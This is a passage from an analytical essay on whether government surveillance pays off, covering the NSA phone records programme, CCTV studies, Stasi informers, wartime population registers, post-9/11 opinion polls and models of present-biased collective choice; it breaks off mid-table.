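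The government's main example was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali armed group al-Shabaab in 2007 and 2008. Common Dreams (2014) quotes a study by the New America Foundation, a think tank, which found that the records had "no discernible impact" on preventing terrorism. According to the study, the FBI waited two months to tap Moalin's phone after the NSA linked him to a Somali number, although officials had defended the database as a way to act quickly.

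The board thought the records had been useful in two other ways. They gave investigators extra leads about the contacts of people they already suspected, though the FBI could find most of these leads itself. In 2009, for example, the FBI gave the NSA the phone number of Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. A search turned up a new number for one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the man. The records could also show that people plotting an attack abroad had no contacts in the United States.

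The board voted three to two to recommend ending the programme. Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing transcript, *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015), that the majority overstated the intrusion and understated the benefit. The database held numbers without names, and analysts could search it only if they had evidence linking a particular number to terrorism. She cared whether the programme might prevent the next large attack, as well as whether it had stopped one lately. She also saw value in learning that there was no domestic threat, since the government might then avoid measures such as grounding every aircraft in the country. Free Government Information notes that Elisebeth Collins Cook, the other dissenter, also objected to judging the programme only by attacks stopped so far.

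The earliest gain was probably ruling out a domestic threat, but even that could come only after officials heard of a plot. The court approved the programme before that gain arrived.

AP reports that some NSA officials also had doubts about bulk collection and by 2013 were ready to stop it. They saw it as an expensive insurance policy with a growing number of gaps because it lacked mobile phone data. In 2015 Congress replaced it with a system that left the records with the phone companies. A statement later published by the oversight board (PCLOB) put the cost of that system at $100 million or more over its short life. The system's specific benefit was to let analysts get the records of a suspect's contacts' contacts fairly quickly. It twice gave the FBI information that the bureau didn't already have.

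The NSA's other work may still have been useful. Stone, a law professor who served on a review group appointed by President Obama, concluded that the agency had helped to thwart numerous plots, although he found the phone records programme highly problematic.

### Gains that can be counted

Street cameras are much easier to evaluate, because ordinary crime is common and police record it. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in places with cameras, compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, at about 37 percent. Crime also fell in housing areas, but the review found no reliable effect on violent crime.

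According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, cameras worked better when staff actively watched the footage and when the authorities combined the cameras with other measures. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the other measures. The evaluation organisation 3ie gives the review a low confidence rating. The newest review listed in POP Center's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, from 2020, is by the same team, so it isn't an independent check.

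Cameras still come closest to fitting the premise that surveillance makes people safer soon. Thieves can start avoiding a car park the week the cameras go up, and a town can compare its crime figures a year later. If the town had 1,000 crimes a year, a 13 percent fall would mean 130 fewer. Random variation in a count of that size is typically about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so the fall would stand out.

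Terrorist attacks are far too rare for a country to measure a surveillance programme's effect by counting them. Suppose a country suffers one attack every ten years and a programme prevents 13 percent of them. The country would have to wait about 2,400 years, long enough to expect 240 attacks, for the reduction to be even twice the random variation in their number. Officials can study individual investigations instead, as the oversight board did, but they can't observe a plot that somebody abandoned for fear of surveillance. ODNI's *Processes for Assessing the Efficacy and Value of Intelligence Programs* (2016), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, repeats the board's warning that the efficacy of any particular programme "is difficult to assess".

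John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, avoid this difficulty in their book *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) by asking how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to be worth its cost. They calculate the yearly benefit as

attacks per year without the measure × loss per attack × share of the risk removed

By one estimate, the increase in American domestic security spending after 2001 was about $75 billion a year. If that spending removed 45 percent of the risk and a typical attack would cause $100 million of damage, there would have to be 1,667 attacks a year without it, or more than four a day, for the spending to break even.

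The answer depends a lot on the size of the attack. If each attack caused a loss of $200 billion, roughly the scale of 11 September, five attacks every six years would be enough to justify the spending. A nuclear explosion in a city could cost far more. Nobody can infer from recent history how many attacks there would be without the measure, because the security spending may be the reason there were so few. The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size, but many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe.

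The same method applies to the phone records. Marshall-Genzer (2015) reports Mueller's estimate that they cost over $100 million a year, based mainly on what phone companies spend on gathering and storing billing records. At $100 million, the programme would pay for itself if it had a 2 percent chance each year of preventing an attack that would cause $5 billion of damage. With that chance, it would still have an 87 percent probability of preventing no such attack in seven years (0.98 to the seventh power). The board's count of zero is therefore weak evidence against Brand's argument about the next large attack.

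The board's better reason for its recommendation was that the FBI could get a suspect's records from phone companies by other legal means. The 2 percent would have to be the extra chance of stopping an attack that came from the NSA already having everyone's records. The calculation also leaves out any loss of privacy, so a programme that only just broke even would not be worth having.

### Informers in East Germany

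The most thorough study of how surveillance harms a society is about East Germany. In the 1980s, its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84 percent of the population, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The study, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), compared people who had lived in places with many informers with people who had lived in places with few.

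Simply comparing counties with more and fewer informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each Stasi district office decided how to watch its territory, so informers were more common on one side of a border than on the other. The central government set policy for both sides, and the districts could not make laws.

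The researchers predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district, to remove the effect of anything peculiar to the county, such as a town with many dissidents. They also checked that neighbouring counties had been similar in the 1920s and 1930s, for example in turnout and unemployment. They assigned each person to the county where she had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, even if she moved later.

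The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people. The table shows the effect of 14 more informers per 10,000, which is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). Some effects are also in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 people | Years measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower | 2003 and 2008 |
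| Reciprocity, a measure of cooperative behaviour | 0.18 standard deviations lower | 2005 and 2010 |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower | 2005 and 2009 |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower | 1990 to 2010 |
| Political engagement | 0.18 standard deviations lower | 1990 to 2010 |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower | 1991 to 2010 |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher | 1991 to 2010 |
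| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower | 1990 to 2010 |

The effect on trust is small for any one person. It would move someone from the middle of the population to a point where about 54 percent of people were more trusting. But the effect was still present 14 and 19 years after the Berlin Wall fell.

The costs arrived at different times. Interest in politics and political engagement were already lower in 1990 to 1992, as was turnout in the 1990 elections. Lichter and colleagues conclude that the Stasi damaged trust while it was operating, not only later, when people read its files. The effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s and were still detectable in the late 2000s. The effects were smaller for people born after 1973, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

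The loss of trust was therefore long-lasting, but not delayed. Someone deciding whether to accept such a system would feel part of the harm almost at once, so present bias would reduce the weight of only the later part. The loss of income is more like a typical delayed cost. Lichter and colleagues link about half of this loss to education, since people from heavily watched counties had 0.28 fewer years of schooling. That could be because the regime kept suspected opponents out of universities, or because people who trust others less invest less in their own training.

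The results depend a good deal on the method. Across all counties, people in places with more informers were slightly more trusting, and the relationship turned negative only when Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties. They suggest that the Stasi sent more informers to places with more trust and better economic prospects. This explanation is plausible, but a reader who doubts the border comparison can't use the simple correlation as evidence that surveillance reduced trust.

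Districts with more informers may also have differed in other ways that affected the results. Lichter and colleagues controlled for political arrests and party membership among local elites, and neither changed the results much. However, they had only 14 districts to compare, and the effect on self-employment was not reliable under two stricter statistical tests. The evidence that lost trust reduced incomes is also only suggestive. The economic effects shrank when the researchers held trust and political participation constant, but they could do this for only about half the sample.

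Their boldest estimate is that the Stasi could account for up to about half the gap in economic performance between East and West Germany. They reached it by extrapolating from the effect of 14 informers per 10,000 people to the removal of the entire network, a change far larger than the differences they observed between neighbours.

The study is also a poor basis for estimating the harm from a call records database in a democracy. The Stasi recruited people's friends to spy on them, punished their relatives, and protected a government that voters couldn't remove. Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to do less harm to trust between friends, but think it could still damage trust in institutions.

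### Registers that outlived their purpose

The Stasi collected information to control people. Governments have also collected records for harmless reasons and then used them against people. These cases are the main support for the fear that a database will become dangerous later.

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities used detailed population registers, which included each person's religion, to help run elections, taxes and public services. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register with their local authorities. About 160,000 people registered, including some with only one or two Jewish grandparents. Officials could check the forms against the population registers, and a new identity card made it hard to hide. Deportations to the death camps began in July 1942. The Germans murdered about 102,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews, or 73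 percent, compared with roughly 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France.

William Seltzer and Margo Anderson argue in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) that the Dutch registration system contributed to this difference. Marnix Croes, in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), points out that survival rates also varied widely within the Netherlands, even though the whole country used the same registration system. He gives more weight to how fiercely the German security police in each area hunted people in hiding. Other historians stress how much control the German police had over deportations and how late networks for hiding people developed.

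These explanations are compatible. A register that existed everywhere can't explain differences between Dutch towns, but it could still have raised the number of deaths in all of them. It is harder to say by how much, because the occupiers got much of their information from the compulsory registration of 1941 and might have got it without the older records. But fewer people might have registered if they had thought that officials couldn't check.

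The delay was much shorter in the United States. The Census Bureau counted the population in April 1940 and recorded everyone's race. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and within days the bureau was producing tables of where Japanese Americans lived. It then gave the army figures for areas as small as city blocks. In 1942 the army removed more than 110,000 people, about two-thirds of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in camps.

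For decades the bureau said it had released only statistics, not information about individuals. In 2007, Seltzer and Anderson published evidence that in 1943 it had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. A 1942 wartime law allowed this. The disclosure came after the removals and concerned people on the other side of the country, so it can't have helped the army find people on the West Coast.

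The tables' importance there is less certain. They helped the army divide the coast into zones and plan transport. But the army posted public notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry to report, and most people obeyed. The FBI had been compiling its own lists of suspects before the war. The army could probably have carried out the removals without the census, though perhaps more slowly.

In both countries the harm followed a sudden political change. When a Dutch clerk wrote down a family's religion in 1935, there was a small chance each year that an invasion would make the record dangerous, and the clerk had no way to predict when.

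### Costs that come at once

Some people change their behaviour as soon as they learn that somebody may be watching. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney compared how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the June 2013 leaks. He took the topics, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016), from a list that the Department of Homeland Security had given its analysts for monitoring social media.

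Views of the Wikipedia articles studied fell by nearly 30 percent, according to Citizen Lab (2016), the research group where Penney was a fellow. They fell further for subjects that people in a separate survey had rated especially sensitive. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) dates the drop to the month when newspapers revealed PRISM, an NSA programme that collected internet communications.

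Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 probably sent many people to these articles, and some of them would have lost interest by June anyway. Fading interest doesn't so easily explain why readers avoided the more sensitive subjects more, but those subjects may also attract the most attention after an attack.

Other studies support this. According to Strategic Study India (2016), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms such as "dirty bomb" and "pandemic" fell after the leaks, in the United States and elsewhere. In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government monitors what people do online. The reminder made people less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular. She chose at random who saw it, so a change in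 the news can't explain the difference.

The oversight board expected more serious effects than people avoiding a few articles. Medine warns that people who do sensitive but lawful work have less reason to trust that their contacts will stay confidential. For example, a source may decide not to call a journalist, or a whistleblower may decide not to call a campaign group. Calls that are never made leave no record, so this harm is about as hard to count as abandoned plots.

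Self-censorship followed the leaks quickly, but it came almost 12 years after the NSA started collecting phone records. For most of that time people didn't know about the programme, so secrecy delayed a harm that would otherwise have come early. When a legislature debates a surveillance law in public, voters can start to censor themselves as soon as they hear about it, so even a strongly present-biased legislator would have no reason to treat self-censorship as a distant problem.

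Wrongful suspicion can also arise soon after surveillance begins. Until the court limited searches to two steps in February 2014, NSA analysts could look up every phone number within three steps of a suspect's. If each number had been in contact with 100 others and none of these contacts overlapped, the first step would reach 100 numbers, the second 10,000 and the third a million. Almost all of them would belong to people with no connection to terrorism.

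Most of those people would never know that their numbers had come up, but a false match can do great harm. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents secretly searched his home and arrested him in May, and a court released him two weeks later. The government apologised and paid him $2 million. Mayfield's fingerprints were on file from his army service, so the harm came many years after the state collected them but only weeks after the attack. People who measure the delay from the day of collection will see this risk as distant, even though the harm could begin with the next investigation once their prints are on file.

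### How small yearly risks add up

Serious abuse of a database may be unlikely in any one year and still be likely in the long run. If the chance is p each year, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one abuse in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of an abuse is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 45 percent (1 − 0.98³⁰).

| Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 50 years |
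|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 92% |

These yearly rates are only illustrations. Nobody knows the true rate, which would probably jump if an authoritarian government came to power. If a legislator is unsure of the rate but thinks it is 2 percent on average, Sozou's formula gives a 30-year chance of about 38 percent instead of 45 percent. Deleting old records limits how much an abuser can find but doesn't prevent the misuse of new ones.

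Suppose the first abuse would do harm of 100 whenever it happened. Over 30 years, the expected harm is 45 to someone who doesn't discount the future. Ordinary discounting lowers this more than present bias does, as with other distant harms. A δ of 0.95 a year reduces it to 24, and adding a β of 0.9 reduces it to 22. A legislator who considers only the coming year, and forgets that the database will probably last longer, sees an expected harm of 2. That mistake could make her underestimate the risk far more than a β of 0.9 would.

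It can take many years of experience to correct a wrong estimate. Medine reports that the board found no sign of deliberate abuse in the phone records programme, only errors due to its size and complexity. But if the risk of abuse were 2 percent a year, there would still be an 87 percent chance of seven years without any. Seven quiet years are therefore weak evidence that the database was safe. The same calculation for Brand's large attack shows that they are weak evidence that it was useless. Some abuses may also stay hidden. At the Senate hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley complained that the Justice Department had not prosecuted any of the few NSA employees who had wilfully abused their surveillance powers.

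Famous cases can't supply the missing rate either. Historians study the Dutch registers and the 1940 census because of what happened to the people in them, and rarely study registers that harmed no one. Suppose that 200 countries had each kept a register for 50 years and that five of these registers had contributed to a catastrophe. That would be five catastrophes in 10,000 years of record-keeping, so each register would have a 0.05 percent chance a year, or about 1.5 percent over 30 years. If only ten countries had kept registers, the same five cases would mean a 1 percent chance a year and 26 percent over 30 years. Foiled plots are also a selected sample, because officials who want to keep a programme choose which of its successes to make public.

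## How citizens judge delayed consequences and react to attacks

Voters also don't know how often abuse occurs, and they usually have to judge a surveillance law before anyone has seen its effects. Political scientists have long assumed that voters give less weight to later effects. Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tested this assumption in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* and wrote that no earlier study of public opinion had examined it directly.

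### Benefits that come years later

*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiment in detail. In February 2008, 1,067 American adults read a short brief explaining that Social Security, the state pension scheme, was heading for financial trouble. Without a reform, taxes would later rise and pensions would fall. The reform would prevent this through smaller tax rises and pension cuts that began at once. In the main comparison, the later losses were either "much larger" than the immediate ones or exactly double. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied whether the trouble would start in 5, 10 or 40 years.

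Support for the reform averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away, a difference about as large as the effect of having a college degree. The gaps between 5 and 10 years and between 10 and 40 years were each about 0.05, but either could be due to chance. The effect might have been larger if everyone had believed the brief. Half of those who read that the problem was 40 years away later estimated that it was 20 years away or less.

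Participants in Jacobs and Matthews's study considered when a reform's benefit would arrive but not its rate of return. The reform returned about 15 percent a year if the benefit came in 5 years and about 2 percent if it came in 40. When the researchers increased the later benefits to keep the return constant, the delay reduced support just as much.

They concluded that people discounted the later benefits mainly because they doubted them. Their evidence was that the delay mattered only to people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money. On a 100-point scale, these people were 18 points less willing to pay for the reform if the benefit was 40 years away instead of 5. People with more trust in how the government spends money showed no detectable difference. The published version adds that people doubted both whether the policy would work and whether later politicians would keep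 the commitment.

This result needs some caution. Trust made no difference when measured with a standard three-question scale, or with either of the two questions that weren't about waste. The pattern was clear only for the question about willingness to pay, and the 18-point gap comes from people who had not read an assurance that the plan would work. There is good reason to expect waste to matter most in a plan to save money for later, but searching several combinations can also turn up a pattern by chance.

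The experiment also couldn't detect present bias. The costs were immediate in every version and even the earliest benefit was five years away, so present bias (β) would reduce all three benefits by the same proportion. A strongly present-biased person would like the reform less, whenever the benefits were due. Jacobs and Matthews's finding of little sign of impatience therefore applies only to ordinary discounting.

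Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, set out to extend several experiments, including a Finnish one by Christensen and Rapeli in which about 830 people each chose seven times between two invented policies. A policy that would bring benefits in five to ten years was as popular as one that would bring them within two. A wait of 20 to 30 years lowered a policy's chance of being chosen by only 3.7 percentage points, whereas a large tax increase lowered it by about 19. Trust made no clear difference, but only 87 participants had high trust in politics, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

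Barnfield tested whether people prefer earlier benefits because they expect to be alive for them. In April 2023, 2,405 people in Britain each made eight choices between policies that would save lives. The policies differed in cost, number of lives saved, delay and policy area (one of the four areas was security). If people cared mainly about their own lifetime, support for a policy should fall most when its benefit is delayed until after they are likely to have died.

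| Age group | Support lost when the benefit moved past the likely end of life | Support lost when both dates came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | 4 points (from 50 to 65 years) | 12 points (from 65 to 100 years) |
| 35 to 54 | 7 points (from 30 to 50 years) | 10 points (from 65 to 100 years) |
| 55 and over | 10 points (from 10 to 30 years) | 8 points (from 65 to 100 years) |

The steps in the table differ in length, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But the oldest group also lost 9 points between 30 and 50 years, when most of them would already be dead. That is almost as much as they lost between 10 and 30 years. The preference for earlier benefits was similar in all four policy areas and weaker than the preference for larger benefits. People much preferred saving 100,000 lives long after their own death to saving 500 within their lifetime.

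People don't seem to disregard an effect just because they won't live to see it, which is somewhat reassuring about privacy harms that fall on a later generation. Barnfield suspects that people prefer earlier benefits because they doubt later ones will arrive, but he didn't vary how certain the benefits were.

How much people care about the future can also change. *Valuing the Future* (2024) surveyed the same 9,500 Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014, and 187 of them became parents in that time. It found that having a child raised support for immediate action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points, compared with similar people who had no child. Prompting people to think about children had a similar effect in two experiments. Barnfield, by contrast, found that parents preferred earlier benefits as much as everyone else did. Both results could be right, since a parent may care more about the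 whole future and still want benefits to come sooner.

*Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* describes a cheap version of the convex time budget for use in surveys. Patience with money, measured this way, predicted views on a local investment with delayed benefits, but not support for more complex policies aimed at the future. A surveillance law is surely one of these more complex policies, because its gains are uncertain and its harms are scattered. Estimates of β and δ from economic experiments may therefore not help predict who supports one.

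### Relief and preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential votes in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, such as flood protection. Yet a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

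Discounting alone can't explain why voters showed no response to preparedness, though it looks like short-sightedness. For a voter with a δ of 0.95 a year and a β of 0.28, the lowest value in the experiments with tedious work, the whole $7.37 would still be worth about $1.50 if it came six years later. That is more than the dollar it cost, and taxpayers across the country would share that cost while her own county got the protection. The next project might be less effective than the average one, but that could explain a weak response, not the lack of one.

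Healy and Malhotra list short-sightedness as only one of five possible reasons why voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness. Relief consists mostly of payments to individuals, whereas flood protection benefits everyone in the area. Relief is also easier to notice and gets more press coverage. Nobody can see how bad a flood would have been without a new barrier, and another president may be in office by the time the barrier holds back the water.

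Voters can't see an attack that didn't happen, so they may give politicians little credit for a surveillance law if they judge it as preparedness, like a flood barrier. But when a legislature passes the law a few weeks after an attack, voters have just seen the damage and can see the government respond. They may then reward the law much as they reward disaster relief, even though it does nothing for the victims.

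### American opinion after September 2001

KFF's *Survey on Civil Liberties* (2001) found in the autumn after the attacks that the vast majority of Americans were willing to give up some civil liberties to fight terrorism. The pollsters warned that this might change if the threat receded. Newser reports that in USA Today/Gallup polls, the share of respondents willing to trade basic liberties for security fell from 47 percent in January 2002 to about 25 percent roughly a decade later.

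In 2011, 54 percent of Americans surveyed chose rights and freedoms over protection from terrorists when they had to pick one, according to the radio station 710 KEEL. The figure comes from AP-NORC's *Civil Liberties and Security* (2011), which had a margin of error of 4.1 points and a response rate of 20 percent, so the true share may not be a majority.

Opinion had shifted similarly before. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 53 percent of Americans with an opinion told the Los Angeles Times that the average person would have to give up some liberties to curb terrorism. When another pollster asked the same question in March 1996, 32 percent agreed.

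*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) examined who was willing to trade civil liberties for security after September 2001. Between mid-November and mid-January, interviewers asked about 1,450 Americans to choose between a security position and a civil liberties position on a series of issues. Asked about the trade in general, 45 percent chose security. On particular issues, the share ranged from 10 percent on nonviolent protest to 72 percent on making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation, with 35 percent on phone tapping. In a Michigan State University press release, Davis said that people "seem to be holding fast to most civil liberties" despite their fear.

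People who felt more threatened were more willing to give up liberties if they trusted the government, but those with little trust resisted however threatened they felt. People who felt no threat and never trusted the government took the civil liberties side on about 70 percent of the issues, compared with just under half for those who felt most threatened and always trusted it. African Americans were much less willing than others to give up liberties.

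Distrust seems to have opposite effects on how people judge pensions and surveillance. A person who distrusts the government doubts she will ever get a pension benefit 40 years away, so she cares less about the future. If the same government wants to store her phone records, she has more reason to expect misuse, so she cares more about a harm that may be years away. Present bias would not produce this difference, because β reduces the weight of every later benefit or harm, regardless of who is responsible for it.

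Davis and Silver continued the survey as *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs* and had some of the same people interviewed again. The table shows percentages, with 679 people in the 2003 column and 349 in the 2004 column.

| Answer | Winter 2001–02 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put civil liberties before security in general | 55 | 50 | 54 |
| Took the civil liberties side on phone tapping | 65 | 61 | 67 |
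| Were concerned about another attack | 85 | 84 | 80 |
| Trusted the government at least most of the time | 51 | 47 | 46 |

Opinion hardly moved in these three years. New participants in 2004 were even less protective of liberties than those in the first winter, and only 42 percent of them put liberties before security in general. The large fall in the Gallup polls may have come later, or may depend on how Gallup worded the question. Opinion may also have already moved back from a peak before the first interviews, which took place two months after the attacks.

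Trust in government, however, had clearly risen and was now falling. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, more than 60 percent of Americans trusted their political authorities just after the attacks, but only about 30 percent did by late 2004. Among people interviewed in both 2003 and 2004, those who lost trust in the government tended to become more supportive of civil liberties. Becoming more or less worried about another attack made no clear difference, though this comparison included only 275 people.

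### Do people see a trade-off?

American pollsters had asked people to choose between privacy and security, which The Conversation (2015) describes as "seemingly opposing" aims. A survey in Friedewald, Burgess and colleagues' *Surveillance, Privacy and Security* did not ask people to make that choice. Between February and June 2014, interviewers telephoned about 27,000 people in 27 European Union countries. They described concrete situations without using the words "privacy" or "security", and asked whether the organisation involved should collect or use the data.

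People rated three practices on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 5 (definitely should not). The average was 2.17 for cameras that read number plates to catch speeding drivers, 2.97 for police use of DNA given for medical research, and 4.22 for an internet provider selling its customers' data. People who trusted institutions objected less to all three.

The researchers concluded that Europeans want both privacy and security and don't see an intrinsic link between them. But wanting both doesn't show that people can have both, or what they would give up if they couldn't. The answers also suggest some conflict, since people who worried about security objected less to these uses of data and people who cared about privacy objected more. The survey is better evidence that opinion depends on who collects the data and why, which a single question about liberty and security can't measure.

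### Three explanations for the rise and fall

People who accept a surveillance power just after an attack and reject it years later may seem to have reversed their preferences. Present bias is one possible reason. They may also have changed their estimate of the danger, or they may have been frightened and failed to foresee that the fear would fade.

Present bias doesn't explain the fall well, because in 2011, as in 2002, the protection would start immediately and most of the harm would come later. An attack does make immediate reassurance more valuable, but then it is fear that changes people's minds, and present bias only adds to its effect.

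Support for surveillance can rise after an attack and later fall because people are responding to new information without making any mistake. For example, a woman might estimate the yearly risk of an attack by dividing the number of attacks she remembers by the number of years she has followed the news. Suppose each attack does 100 units of harm, and a surveillance law would prevent half of all attacks but do 4 units of harm a year through lost privacy.

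| Time | Attacks and years | Estimated yearly risk | Yearly gain from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second attack | 1 in 20 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Just after it | 2 in 20 | 10% | 5 |
| Five quiet years later | 2 in 25 | 8% | 4 |
| Ten quiet years later | 2 in 30 | 6.7% | 3.3 |

The citizen opposes the law before the second attack, supports it for the next five years and then opposes it again. Each year without an attack lowers her estimate of how often attacks happen, as it would for anyone unsure of the rate. People may learn about the government in the same way, which would fit the finding that opinion changed with trust.

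Citizens learn about attacks more readily than about harm to privacy. People usually hear about an attack within hours, but Friedewald and colleagues point out that the consequences of privacy violations may become visible only after a long delay, when it is hard to prove what caused them. Someone who responds sensibly to the news she gets may therefore underestimate the harm to privacy even if she isn't present-biased.

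A frightened person makes a different mistake by expecting to feel as afraid in two years as she does today, so she may accept a permanent power when a temporary one would do. The link between feeling threatened and giving up liberties fits this explanation and the previous one equally well, because someone who says she is concerned about another attack may be afraid, may think an attack likely, or both.

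Opinion can also move without any news or change in timing. Davis and Silver's interviewers asked people who supported the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge, and 42 percent moved towards the civil liberties side. When the interviewers asked opponents to suppose that detention would prevent other crimes, 43 percent moved towards security. Almost everyone must already have known that detention might hold innocent people or prevent crimes. Many people may answer according to the consequence they have in mind, which after an attack is likely to be another attack.

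Better data could separate the three explanations. Soon after an attack, researchers could ask people about a surveillance power that starts today and about the same power starting in a year. They could also ask people to predict whether they would support introducing the power after two years without another attack, then ask them again two years later. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that people expect the danger to be the same next year and that anyone with present bias is naive.

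| Explanation | Start today or in a year | Prediction of her own later support |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | More support if it starts today | Too low |
| New information | Equal support | Right on average |
| Misjudged fear | Equal support | Too high |

The naive person's prediction is too low because she doesn't expect to be present-biased in two years. A sophisticated person would predict her future bias correctly, so only the question about the starting date would reveal it.

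The researchers would also need to ask separately how likely people think an attack is and how afraid they feel. They could then give randomly chosen participants reliable evidence that the danger has fallen. People who are responding to information should change their minds at once, while frightened people may not. To measure the rise as well as the fall, the researchers would need answers from before the attack. Since nobody knows when an attack will happen, the questions would have to be added to an existing survey that interviews the same people every year.

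## From individual choices to democratic decisions

A country could act as if it had present bias even if none of its citizens did. It is enough for them to differ in how patient they are. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved this for any group that chooses whatever gives its members the greatest total satisfaction.

### A present-biased group of consistent people

Suppose a country has two citizens who both discount exponentially, one with a yearly δ of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. The table shows the weight each gives to a future payoff, and the average of the two.

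| Delay | Impatient citizen | Patient citizen | Average | Fall in the average over the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 24% |
| 3 years | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 19% |
| 10 years | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 10% |

Each citizen discounts the future at their own constant annual rate, but the group's annual rate is lower for more distant years. Impatient citizens give little weight to what happens in ten years, so the patient citizens' preferences mostly determine how much weight the group gives it.

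Suppose a surveillance bill would bring each of them a gain of 100 when it takes effect and a harm of 140 a year later.

| | Impatient citizen | Patient citizen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill starts today | +30 | −26 | +2 |
| Bill starts in a year | +15 | −23.4 | −4.2 |

Neither citizen changes her mind about the bill, but postponing it halves the impatient citizen's support and reduces the patient citizen's opposition by only a tenth. The group therefore rejects the bill when it would start a year later, but passes it the next year, when it would start immediately.

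In this example, the group reverses itself whenever the harm is between 132 and 143. If the two discount factors were 0.90 and 0.98, it would reverse itself only when the harm was between 106.2 and 106.4. Even if the harm came ten years after the gain, the range would be only about 169 to 172. Citizens' discount factors have to differ a great deal before this effect matters much.

Averaging across people who differ in patience can reproduce the familiar formulas exactly. Jackson and Yariv show that if people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at a delay of t years is 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with an α of 1. Sozou's argument is similar, but he averages over one person's guesses about a risk. In a variant of another of Jackson and Yariv's examples, a tenth of the population cares only about the present and everyone else has the same δ.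 The group then gives a payoff at any later date a weight of 0.9δᵗ, as a single person with a β of 0.9 would. An economist who pools many people's answers may therefore find a present bias that none of them has.

Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty participants each made 38 choices on behalf of three other people. The researchers gave each recipient an artificial discount factor and used it to calculate the value of "later" payments to her, without making anyone wait. The participants' own impatience therefore couldn't affect the results.

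In one pair of choices, two of the recipients had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. An early payment was worth 105 to each of them, and a larger, later one was worth 32 and 144. The early payment gave the higher total, 210 against 176. When the researchers delayed both payments by one period, the totals became 116 and 136, so the later payment was better. More than a third of participants switched in this way. Over all such pairs, 75 percent of participants were present-biased and only one of the 60 was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the others also cared about how equally it was shared. We can't tell from the experiment how officials behave, but it shows that people who try to be fair to others with different discount factors can look short-sighted.

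### Ways of deciding that escape the result

A planner who tries to avoid the problem by discounting everything at the citizens' average δ can end up overruling all of them. Consider two bills that change everyone's well-being over three years, and three citizens with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. The last three columns show what each bill is worth to each citizen, compared with passing no bill.

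| | This year | Next year | Year after | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A | +1 | −6 | +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
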